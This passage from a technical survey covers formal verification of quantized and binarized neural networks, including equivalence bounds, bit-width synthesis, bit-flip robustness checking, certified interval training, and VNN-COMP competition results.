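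| | Radius 3 | Radius 6 | Radius 13 | Radius 19 | Radius 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width, plain zonotope | 2.3 | 7.7 | 175 | 512 | 1,108 |
| Width, constrained zonotope | 1.4 | 4.7 | 112 | 327 | 706 |
| Width, QEBVerif's symbolic analysis | 8.5 | 14.9 | 74 | 194 | 435 |
| Time, plain zonotope | 1 ms | 1 ms | 3 ms | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Time, constrained zonotope | 94 ms | 170 ms | 413 ms | 541 ms | 691 ms |
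| Time, QEBVerif's symbolic analysis | 422 ms | 485 ms | 611 ms | 641 ms | 660 ms |

At the two smallest radii, constrained zonotopes gave intervals about 70 to 85 percent narrower and took 65 to 80 percent less time. At radius 13 and above, QEBVerif's symbolic analysis gave the narrower intervals.

Most of the advantage of constrained zonotopes over QEBVerif comes from the 6-bit networks. At radius 6, the bound widths were 5.1 for constrained zonotopes and 34.3 for QEBVerif at 6 bits, 5.1 and 7.6 at 8 bits, and 3.7 and 2.8 at 10 bits. At radius 19, the zonotope bounds varied by less than 0.3 percent between bit-widths, so they provided almost no information about the effect of quantization.

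The looseness at large radii probably comes from the method approximating each network's neurons separately. Treating the two networks' inputs as independent does not seem to be the cause, because the average width stayed at 361 when Debbas and colleagues tried sharing the input variables.

The narrowest average interval in the table is 1.4 wide. An interval of that width extends at least 0.7 to one side of zero, so it is too wide to prove the error limits of 0.05 to 0.4 used for ACAS Xu in QEBVerif's evaluation. The comparison leaves out QEBVerif's solver stage, which could tighten the results of either analysis.

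### Equivalence within a tolerance

*Parallel Verification for δ-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) bounds the change in all scores at once. It calls two networks $\delta$-equivalent on a region if every score differs by less than $\delta$ for every input in the region. This is the error bound that the transfer condition requires, so a lead of at least $2\delta$ is enough. The paper considers all real-valued inputs in the region, including those between pixel levels, and counts input rounding as part of the quantization error.

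Huang and colleagues' tool, EQEV, supports the arbitrary scales and zero-points used in PyTorch. They describe QEBVerif's simpler quantization rule as a toy scheme, although the MAX7800x chips use a power-of-two rule much like it.

Encoding two networks roughly doubles the size of the problem, so EQEV divides the work among 336 processors. With ten classes, an error of $\delta$ or more can occur in 20 ways, because each score can be too high or too low. EQEV checks each case separately. If a case takes too long, EQEV splits the range of that score in the quantized network into up to 14 parts and solves them in parallel. It also keeps working on the unsplit case, which sometimes finishes first.

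For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, EQEV found an error of at least 1 within radius 4 of each of the 100 test images and proved that the error stayed below 3 around all of them. The original network's lead must therefore exceed 2 for a robustness proof to carry over, and a lead of 6 is always enough.

Tolerances close to the true maximum error are much harder. The table shows how many of the 100 images remained undecided after 30 minutes at radius 4.

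| Network and method | $\delta=1.7$ | $\delta=1.9$ | $\delta=2.1$ | $\delta=2.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 100, Gurobi with 20 threads | 97 | 86 | 46 | 18 |
| One layer of 100, EQEV | 36 | 61 | 25 | 6 |
| Two layers of 100, Gurobi with 20 threads | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two layers of 100, EQEV | 35 | 62 | 73 | 92 |

Part of EQEV's advantage comes from using far more processors. But a second parallel method, which splits the problem on ReLUs, used the same 336 processors and did little better than Gurobi alone.

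Huang and colleagues also asked whether the networks are equivalent over the entire input space. For three of the four networks they tested, EQEV found inputs on which a score differed by at least 20. For the fourth, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, its result was inconclusive. These inputs may look nothing like digits, but a proof for the entire input space would have to cover them. Error bounds are therefore more useful in small regions around realistic inputs.

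With a check at run time, the error doesn't have to be small everywhere. By the same argument as before, if the quantized network's lead exceeds $2e$, the original must choose the same class. A related method, presented at SPLASH (2025), a conference on programming languages and software, computes an upper limit on the confidence with which a quantized network can disagree with the original. Any classification made with confidence above that limit must match the original's, so a correction system has to handle only the rest.

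### Certificates for most inputs

In SimCert, Li and colleagues certify that the error is at most $\epsilon$ on at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the input region, measured by volume, rather than on every input.

SimCert tracks both networks together and bounds the output error above and below by linear expressions in the inputs. It then bounds the probability that a random input pushes either expression past $\epsilon$. Earlier work used Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of each input. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance and gives a tighter bound when the error varies little.

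In their example, the input $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and the error lies between $0.09x-0.45$ and $0.03x+0.40$. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the error stays within 0.5 with a probability of at least 13.9 percent, and Bernstein's raises this to 23.6 percent. Both bounds are very loose, because only the lower expression can go beyond the limit, and only for $x < -5/9$, so the probability is actually at least 78 percent. This calculation is trivial with one input but harder with many inputs that each have a different weight.

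SimCert also covers pruning, which removes neurons from a network. It replaces each removed neuron with one that always outputs zero, so that the original and pruned networks have the same structure. Li and colleagues report that SimCert certifies larger regions than earlier methods on ACAS Xu, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Transferring a robustness proof with such certificates weakens the guarantee further, because all scores must stay within $\epsilon$ at the same time. If each of ten scores stays within $\epsilon$ on 99 percent of the region, all ten are guaranteed to do so together on at least 90 percent of it.

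### Choosing bit-widths that preserve a property

The methods above analyze a network that is already quantized. In *Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead choose the number of bits for each layer so that the quantized network keeps a given property. Their tool, Quadapter, does this in two passes.

- The backward pass starts from the required output. For each layer, it finds a set of values from which the rest of the original network is certain to produce that output. The tool starts from the bounds that DeepPoly computes for the layer and uses linear programming to find how far it can widen them.
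- The forward pass quantizes one layer at a time. It tries 1 fractional bit, then 2, and so on up to 16, and keeps the first choice for which every value that the quantized layer can produce lies within the layer's safe set. Once this holds, the property is safe however the tool quantized the earlier layers.

The strict requirement often forces early layers to use many bits. A relaxed version lets some hidden neurons, for example a quarter of them, leave their safe sets. It remains sound because the output layer still has to pass the full check.

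For each network, Zhang and colleagues posed 250 tasks, covering 50 images and radii from 1 to 5. The table shows the MNIST results and lists the average bit-width of each layer's weights in order, ending with the output layer.

| Hidden layers | Original accuracy | Strict: solved, bits, accuracy | Relaxed: solved, bits, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.8% | 250; 6, 3; 95.6% | 250; 4, 4; 96.6% |
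| 100, 100 | 97.6% | 248; 8, 6, 3; 94.1% | 249; 5, 4, 4; 96.4% |
| 100, 100, 100 | 97.4% | 175; 11, 9, 6, 3; 95.5% | 208; 8, 5, 4, 4; 96.1% |
| 512, 512 | 98.2% | 228; 8, 6, 3; 94.5% | 227; 4, 4, 4; 97.0% |

Each solution in the table preserves robustness around only one image, but a device uses the same set of bit-widths for all images. Choosing the largest width required for any image might not preserve robustness, because adding bits can reduce it. The tool would have to recheck the chosen widths for every image.

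Quadapter looks for shared bit-widths when the property is the absence of trojan triggers. For 3-by-3-pixel triggers on the smallest MNIST network, it succeeded in 49 of 50 tasks, with an average of 12 bits in the first layer. The resulting guarantee is statistical because it relies on a random sample of images.

Quadapter quantizes only weights and biases. Its proofs do not cover the rounding of neuron values, so they do not apply directly to an integer-only chip.

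An earlier tool, *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022), selects bit-widths, checks whether the quantized network is still equivalent to the original, and uses any counterexample to improve the next selection.

### Bit flips in stored weights

A fault in memory also replaces one set of weights with a slightly different one, so similar methods apply. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads certain rows of a memory chip until charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips bits there. The attacker does not need access to the network's own memory.

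Chips store signed integers in two's complement, where the highest bit counts negatively. Flipping that bit in an 8-bit weight of 85 subtracts 128 and leaves −43. A flip in the exponent of a floating-point weight can multiply its value by an enormous factor, but quantization limits the change. Under the scaling rule that Zhang and colleagues assume in their work on bit flips, one flip changes an 8-bit weight by at most 128/127 of the largest weight or bias in the layer.

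A single bit flip can still change the predicted class. In one 4-bit example, the two output scores are 0 and −0.143, so the first class wins. One output weight is −1, stored as 1111 in binary. Flipping one of its bits can turn it into 7, −5, −3 or −2. If it becomes 7, the second score rises to 1 and the second class wins.

BFAVerifier, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, considers attackers who can alter up to $\mathfrak{m}$ parameters and flip up to $\mathfrak{n}$ bits in each. It either proves that no such attack can make the network violate a property in a given input region, or identifies the parameters through which an attack could succeed. The default is one parameter, because the usual attack tools typically flip only one bit. Zhang and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, like ordinary verification.

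The simplest method would be to verify every altered network separately. An MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has 79,510 weights and biases, so at 8 bits each there are 636,080 possible single-bit flips. If an attacker can flip up to four bits in one parameter, each parameter has 162 possible altered values.

BFAVerifier instead represents the attacked parameter as an interval that covers all these values, and computes linear bounds for the rest of the network much as DeepPoly does. The interval can include values that no attack produces. In the 4-bit example, it extends from −5 to 7, but no single flip gives any value from 0 to 6. The tool can therefore split the interval into smaller ones. If the bounds still fail to prove the property, it passes an exact encoding to a mixed-integer linear programming solver.

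Zhang and colleagues tested MNIST and ACAS Xu networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and 4- to 8-bit parameters against attacks that flip one to four bits. The interval method was up to 30 times faster than checking each altered network with DeepPoly and proved a similar number of properties. The solver settled many of the remaining cases. For most of the normally trained networks in the benchmark, BFAVerifier proved that no permitted attack could succeed.

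These proofs depend on how the device uses the stored integers. BFAVerifier assumes that the device converts them back to real numbers and runs the network in floating point. On an integer-only chip, rounding and clamping neuron values could change the network's output, with or without a flipped bit.

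## Approximate proofs, certified training and competition results

Running the 8-bit MNIST network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons once takes about 52,500 multiplications. Boolector took a median of 3 hours 41 minutes to decide one robustness query about this network. Interval analysis bounds every neuron in it with roughly the computation of two runs, but can fail to prove a true property, as it does for the 15-input region of QVIP's example network. Researchers have tried to reduce these failures by training networks whose intervals stay narrow and by computing tighter bounds for already trained networks.

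### Passing intervals through rounding and clamping

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, used interval analysis for both training and verification. They call the training method QA-IBP. It stores the range of each input $k$ as a centre $\mu_k$ and a half-width $r_k$. For a neuron with integer weights $w_k$ and bias $b$, the sum then has

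$$\text{centre } \sum_k w_k\mu_k+b, \qquad \text{half-width } \sum_k |w_k|\,r_k$$

The method rounds and clamps the two ends of this range just as the network does with an ordinary value. This is sound because neither operation reverses the order of two numbers. The same argument applies to any activation function that never decreases, such as the sigmoid.

In QVIP's example, the first input lies between 8 and 12 and the second between 0 and 2, so their centres are 10 and 1 and their half-widths are 2 and 1. The first hidden neuron has weights 9 and −20, so its sum has centre 70 and half-width 38 and lies between 32 and 108. Dividing by 16 and rounding gives 2 to 7. The inputs (8, 2) and (12, 0) reach the two ends of this range, so the bounds are exact at this neuron. They become loose at the next layer, where the analysis treats the hidden values as independent.

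Both sums are matrix multiplications, and the remaining steps apply the same operations to every neuron, so a graphics processor can bound a whole batch of images at once. SAT and linear programming solvers are poorly suited to graphics processors because they make long chains of decisions that depend on earlier ones. If the graphics processor represents the integers in 32-bit floating point, the sums must stay small enough to be exact. A centre can be a half-integer, which needs one extra binary digit, so the safe limit is $2^{23}$ instead of $2^{24}$.

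### Training on the bounds

Ordinary training penalizes wrong answers on single images. QA-IBP penalizes bounds that leave room for a wrong answer. If $l_j$ is the lower bound on the correct class's score and $u_i$ the upper bound on the score of a wrong class $i$, the loss for one image is

$$L=\sum_{i\ne j}\max(0,\;u_i-l_j)$$

In the example, the bounds put the first class's score at 11 or less and the second's at 7 or more, so the loss is 4. Once $l_j$ exceeds every $u_i$, the loss is zero and the bounds alone prove robustness around that image. The method uses the straight-through estimator for the gradient.

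Lechner and colleagues trained 8-bit convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST, raising the radius gradually from 0 to 4. Training ran for 5 million steps of 512 images each, or nearly 43,000 passes over the 60,000 training images. Verification afterwards takes little time, with a limit of 20 seconds per image.

The table compares the share of images that each method proved to be both correctly classified and robust. Radius 0 gives ordinary accuracy.

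| Method | MNIST, radius 0 | Radius 1 | Radius 4 | Fashion MNIST, radius 0 | Radius 1 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-vectors, Giacobbe and colleagues | 97.1% | 92% | 0% | 85.6% | 44% | 0% |
| Bit-vectors, Henzinger and colleagues | 97.1% | 99% | 53% | 85.6% | 76% | 36% |
| QA-IBP | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

The large gain at radius 4 mixes two effects. The bit-vector tools verified smaller 6-bit networks that were not trained for robustness, and their scores of zero reflect timeouts rather than vulnerable networks. They also tested at most 100 images per setting, which explains how 99 percent at radius 1 can exceed the accuracy of 97.1 percent. QA-IBP's figures cover the full test sets. The comparison does show that a network trained for interval analysis can be verified in seconds, at radii where solvers mostly ran out of time on ordinary networks.

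### Completeness by splitting the region

Interval analysis becomes a complete method for quantized networks if it can split the input region. When the bounds fail to prove robustness, Lechner and colleagues' algorithm runs a gradient-based attack inside the region. If the attack also fails, the algorithm halves the region along its widest input and checks each half separately.

The process must end because a quantized network has finitely many inputs. In the worst case, every piece shrinks to a single input, where the lower and upper bounds are equal and give a definite answer. This argument doesn't apply to a real-valued network, which has infinitely many inputs in any region.

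The algorithm as printed does not handle ties correctly. Its test requires the correct class to score strictly higher, but the network resolves ties in favour of the earlier class. If only one input remains and its tie resolves to the correct class, the test fails even though no attack exists, and the algorithm cannot split any further. Applying the network's tie rule in the test would fix this.

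Completeness also contributed almost nothing within 20 seconds per image. The next table gives the share of images left undecided.

| | MNIST, radius 1 | MNIST, radius 4 | Fashion MNIST, radius 1 | Fashion MNIST, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds and one attack | 0.35% | 3.51% | 3.96% | 19.23% |
| With splitting | 0.35% | 3.47% | 3.93% | 18.51% |

Splitting settled 4 more of the 10,000 MNIST images at radius 4, and 72 more Fashion MNIST images. Each image has 784 pixels, so halving the range of one pixel barely tightens the bounds, and the number of pieces can double with every further split. Lechner and colleagues therefore credit most of the gains to the training.

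### Where interval training breaks down

On CIFAR-10, the method involved a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The balance depended on weight decay, a setting that controls how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero.

| Weight decay | Accuracy | Certified, radius 1 | Certified, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 0.00005 | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| 0.00001 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

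Lechner and colleagues traced the problem to the clamp. Even when a neuron's ordinary value is well within the representable range, the ends of its interval can fall outside it. The clamp then holds those ends at the limits, where small changes to the weights have no effect, so the gradient is zero and training stops improving the bounds. Real-valued ReLU networks have no upper limit, so they avoid half of this problem. Larger networks failed in the same way on all three data sets, including MNIST. Lechner and colleagues suggest, as future work, number formats whose range adapts to the intervals during training.

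### Binarized networks as polynomial constraints

Tighter bounds can help when retraining is not an option. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, describe each binarized neuron by polynomials. If $s$ is the neuron's sum after normalization and $y$ its output, then

$$y^2=1, \qquad y\,s\ge 0$$

The equation forces $y$ to be +1 or −1, and the inequality gives it the same sign as $s$. When $s=0$, the constraints allow both values, although the network outputs +1. Allowing the extra value can make a proof harder to find, but any proof found is still valid.

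One checks robustness by minimizing the correct class's lead over a wrong class, subject to these constraints and with the input confined to the region. If the minimum is positive, no input in the region can produce that wrong class. Finding the minimum exactly is as hard as the original problem, so Yang and colleagues compute a lower bound. They replace each product of two variables with a new variable, and require the new variables to satisfy only some of the properties that products have. The main one is that the square of any weighted sum of the variables cannot be negative. The result is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves efficiently at moderate sizes.

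For example, suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 1 or −1. The smallest possible value of $ab+bc+ca$ is then −1. If the three products could be any numbers between −1 and 1, the minimum would be −3. Requiring squares to be nonnegative raises this lower bound to −1.5, because $(a+b+c)^2 = 3+2(ab+bc+ca)$. The new bound is closer to the true minimum, and finding it doesn't require trying any combination of signs.

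With only the two constraints above, the bound can be worse than the straight-line bounds that Amir and colleagues used in Marabou. Yang and colleagues prove this and repair it with constraints that look redundant. Take a neuron with $n$ weights of +1 or −1, a bias $b$ and a weighted sum $t$ before the bias is added, so that $t$ never exceeds $n$. Then

$$(y-1)(t+b)\ge 0, \qquad (y+1)(n-t)\ge 0$$

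Both hold for every input, so in the exact problem they change nothing. In the relaxed problem the product $yt$ has become a variable of its own, and they limit what it can be. Adding the two lines cancels $yt$ and leaves

$$y\;\ge\;\frac{2(t+b)}{n+b}-1$$

This is Marabou's lower line, with $n+b$ as the largest possible sum. A mirrored pair of constraints gives the upper line, so the new bound is always at least as tight as the linear one.

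The computation also uses the network's layered structure, since each neuron interacts directly only with neurons in adjacent layers. For a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 neurons each, a single matrix would have to cover 1,784 variables. The method instead uses 1,284 overlapping groups of 501 variables and gets the same bound.

### Tightness and time

Yang and colleagues tested two MNIST networks of this size, both more than 95 percent accurate, on the first 100 test images. One had 34 percent of its weights set to zero and the other 19 percent. Gurobi had up to 600 seconds per image to solve the exact version. The table shows how many images were proved robust and the average time over all images, including timeouts.

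| Zero weights | Radius, gray levels | Proved, linear | Proved, polynomial | Proved, exact | Time, polynomial | Time, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 0.25 | 83 | 91 | 95 | 3.6 s | 0.04 s |
| 34% | 0.5 | 31 | 60 | 94 | 6.7 s | 1.2 s |
| 34% | 1 | 1 | 21 | 50 | 11 s | 252 s |
| 34% | 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 38 s | 428 s |
| 19% | 0.25 | 14 | 59 | 95 | 12 s | 2.2 s |
| 19% | 0.5 | 0 | 23 | 63 | 42 s | 221 s |
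| 19% | 0.75 | 0 | 9 | 19 | 139 s | 456 s |

The polynomial bound is clearly tighter than the linear one, which takes less than a tenth of a second to compute. On the first network, the polynomial bound closed an average of 21 to 53 percent of the gap between the linear bound and the lowest lead found by random sampling, with larger shares at larger radii. Sampling rarely finds the true minimum, so the polynomial bound probably closed a larger share of the gap between the linear bound and that minimum.

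The relaxation compares less favourably with exact solving. Gurobi proved more images robust in every row and also found counterexamples, which the relaxation cannot do. The average speedup of 4.5 that the paper reports is due in large part to images on which the relaxation was inconclusive and Gurobi ran for a long time. On the images that the relaxation did prove robust, Gurobi was faster in five of the seven rows. The relaxation was faster only at the largest radius for each network, taking 27 seconds against Gurobi's 192 for one and 52 against 187 for the other.

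The radii are also very small. In five rows the radius is below one gray level, so the region contains no 8-bit image except the original. The proof is therefore useful only when the input has finer steps than 8-bit images, for example after rescaling. QVIP used radii of up to 30 gray levels, though on smaller networks.

The method does better when the region limits the Euclidean distance from the image. That limit is a quadratic constraint, which fits naturally into the relaxation but slows Gurobi down. In three of six settings, the relaxation verified more images than the exact solver, for instance 36 against 30 in one setting and 13 against 6 in another.

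The relaxation also scaled to a CIFAR-10 network with hidden layers of 5,000 and 800 neurons. This network has about 19 million weights, more than half of them zero, and classifies only 47.7 percent of test images correctly. At a radius of 0.2/255, the relaxation proved 4 of 22 correctly classified images robust, taking between 6 and 20 minutes for each. Gurobi proved one robust within an hour and found counterexamples for 12.

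Yang and colleagues point out that rounding errors can affect exact solvers too. The sign function jumps at zero, so if Gurobi computes a sum of about $-2\times10^{-14}$, rounding error may have decided the neuron's output. They therefore had Gurobi use a margin of $10^{-7}$ around zero. For their own bound, they argue that interval arithmetic can enclose the rounding errors of the optimization. Neither measure accounts for rounding inside the deployed network, whose first layer sums non-binary pixel values.

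### Binarized traffic-sign networks in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, runs all tools on the same problems. Since 2023 its problems have included three binarized networks that recognize German traffic signs, proposed by Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara. According to *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023), the organizers said no tool from the 2022 competition could handle these networks.

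| Image size | One-bit parameters | Real-valued parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,772,896 | 2,368 | 96.5% |
| 48 × 48 | 904,288 | 832 | 95.3% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 0 | 81.5% |

The real-valued parameters belong to batch normalization. The network without them is about 14 points less accurate, though it also takes smaller images as input and has a different architecture.

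Each network comes with three images and five radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15), for a total of 45 robustness problems, each with a 480-second time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists results for four tools on the traffic-sign benchmark. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem where they are too loose. It found 42 counterexamples, Marabou 19 and PyRAT 8. No tool proved any instance robust. NeuralSAT received 35 penalties, which the organizers give for wrong answers and for missing counterexamples. A footnote attributes these penalties to another benchmark, but the detailed results list all 35 under traffic signs.

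The benchmark stayed in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 13 tools entered the latest edition and only three solved any of the traffic-sign problems. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck found 22 and PyRAT found one. Vibecheck's developers wrote it with Claude Code in two months. No tool gave a wrong answer this time, and again none produced a proof.

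The lack of proofs is weak evidence about the tools because few of the claims could have been true. In 2023, 42 of the 45 claims had valid counterexamples, which left at most 3 that could be proved. In 2026, at most 9 could be. The networks are accurate but were not trained for robustness, and most of the radii are far larger than those at which the polynomial method succeeded. A benchmark for proving robustness would need smaller radii or more robust networks.

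The organizers also changed how they check counterexamples, so the drop from 42 to 36 doesn't mean that α,β-CROWN got worse. Earlier editions accepted inputs slightly outside the stated region. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly inside it, and the organizers ran the network in a fixed software environment, tolerating an error of $10^{-4}$ in the outputs. That tolerance is less useful for binarized networks, because rounding can flip a hidden value from +1 to −1 and change a score by 2. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the organizers' run also uses finite precision and may differ from the real arithmetic that many verifiers assume.

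Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 overview of the competition's benchmarks lists a quantized network with more than one bit per number, and the traffic-sign benchmark is the only entry with sign activations. The competition therefore provides no independent test of tools such as QVIP and EQV.

### What the larger networks give up

Exact methods have handled a network of nearly the same size. The largest traffic-sign network in the competition has 1.8 million parameters, and the fully connected traffic-sign network that Cheng and colleagues verified exactly has about 1.7 million weights. But they proved an easier property, that two classes cannot both score 95 percent or more. The competition networks are also convolutional, so the same number of weights produces many more constraints.

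The largest multi-bit network that EQV verified exactly has 1,034 neurons after the input layer and 669,000 weights. The CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues has 5,810 neurons and almost 30 times as many weights, but each weight has only one bit. The perturbation radius is also less than one gray level, and the relaxation alone left 18 of the 22 images undecided.

The CIFAR-10 results also show how much accuracy is lost in exchange for proofs. The real-valued networks in the next table come from a set that VNN-COMP added in 2026 as recent examples of training for provable robustness. On these networks, α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

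| Network | Radius, gray levels | Accuracy | Certified | Arithmetic assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, QA-IBP | 1 | 39.6% | 34.1% | integer |
| 8-bit, QA-IBP | 4 | 30.0% | 22.4% | integer |
| Binarized, Jia and Rinard | 2 | about 47% | 30.5% | one-bit |
| Real-valued, 2026 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | real |
| Real-valued, 2026 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | real |

The real-valued network certifies more images at radius 8 than the 8-bit network does at radius 1. Part of this gap reflects four years of progress in training methods, and applying the newer methods to integer networks may narrow it. The 2026 network can't simply be quantized instead, because its proofs would carry over only where its lead is more than twice the quantization error.
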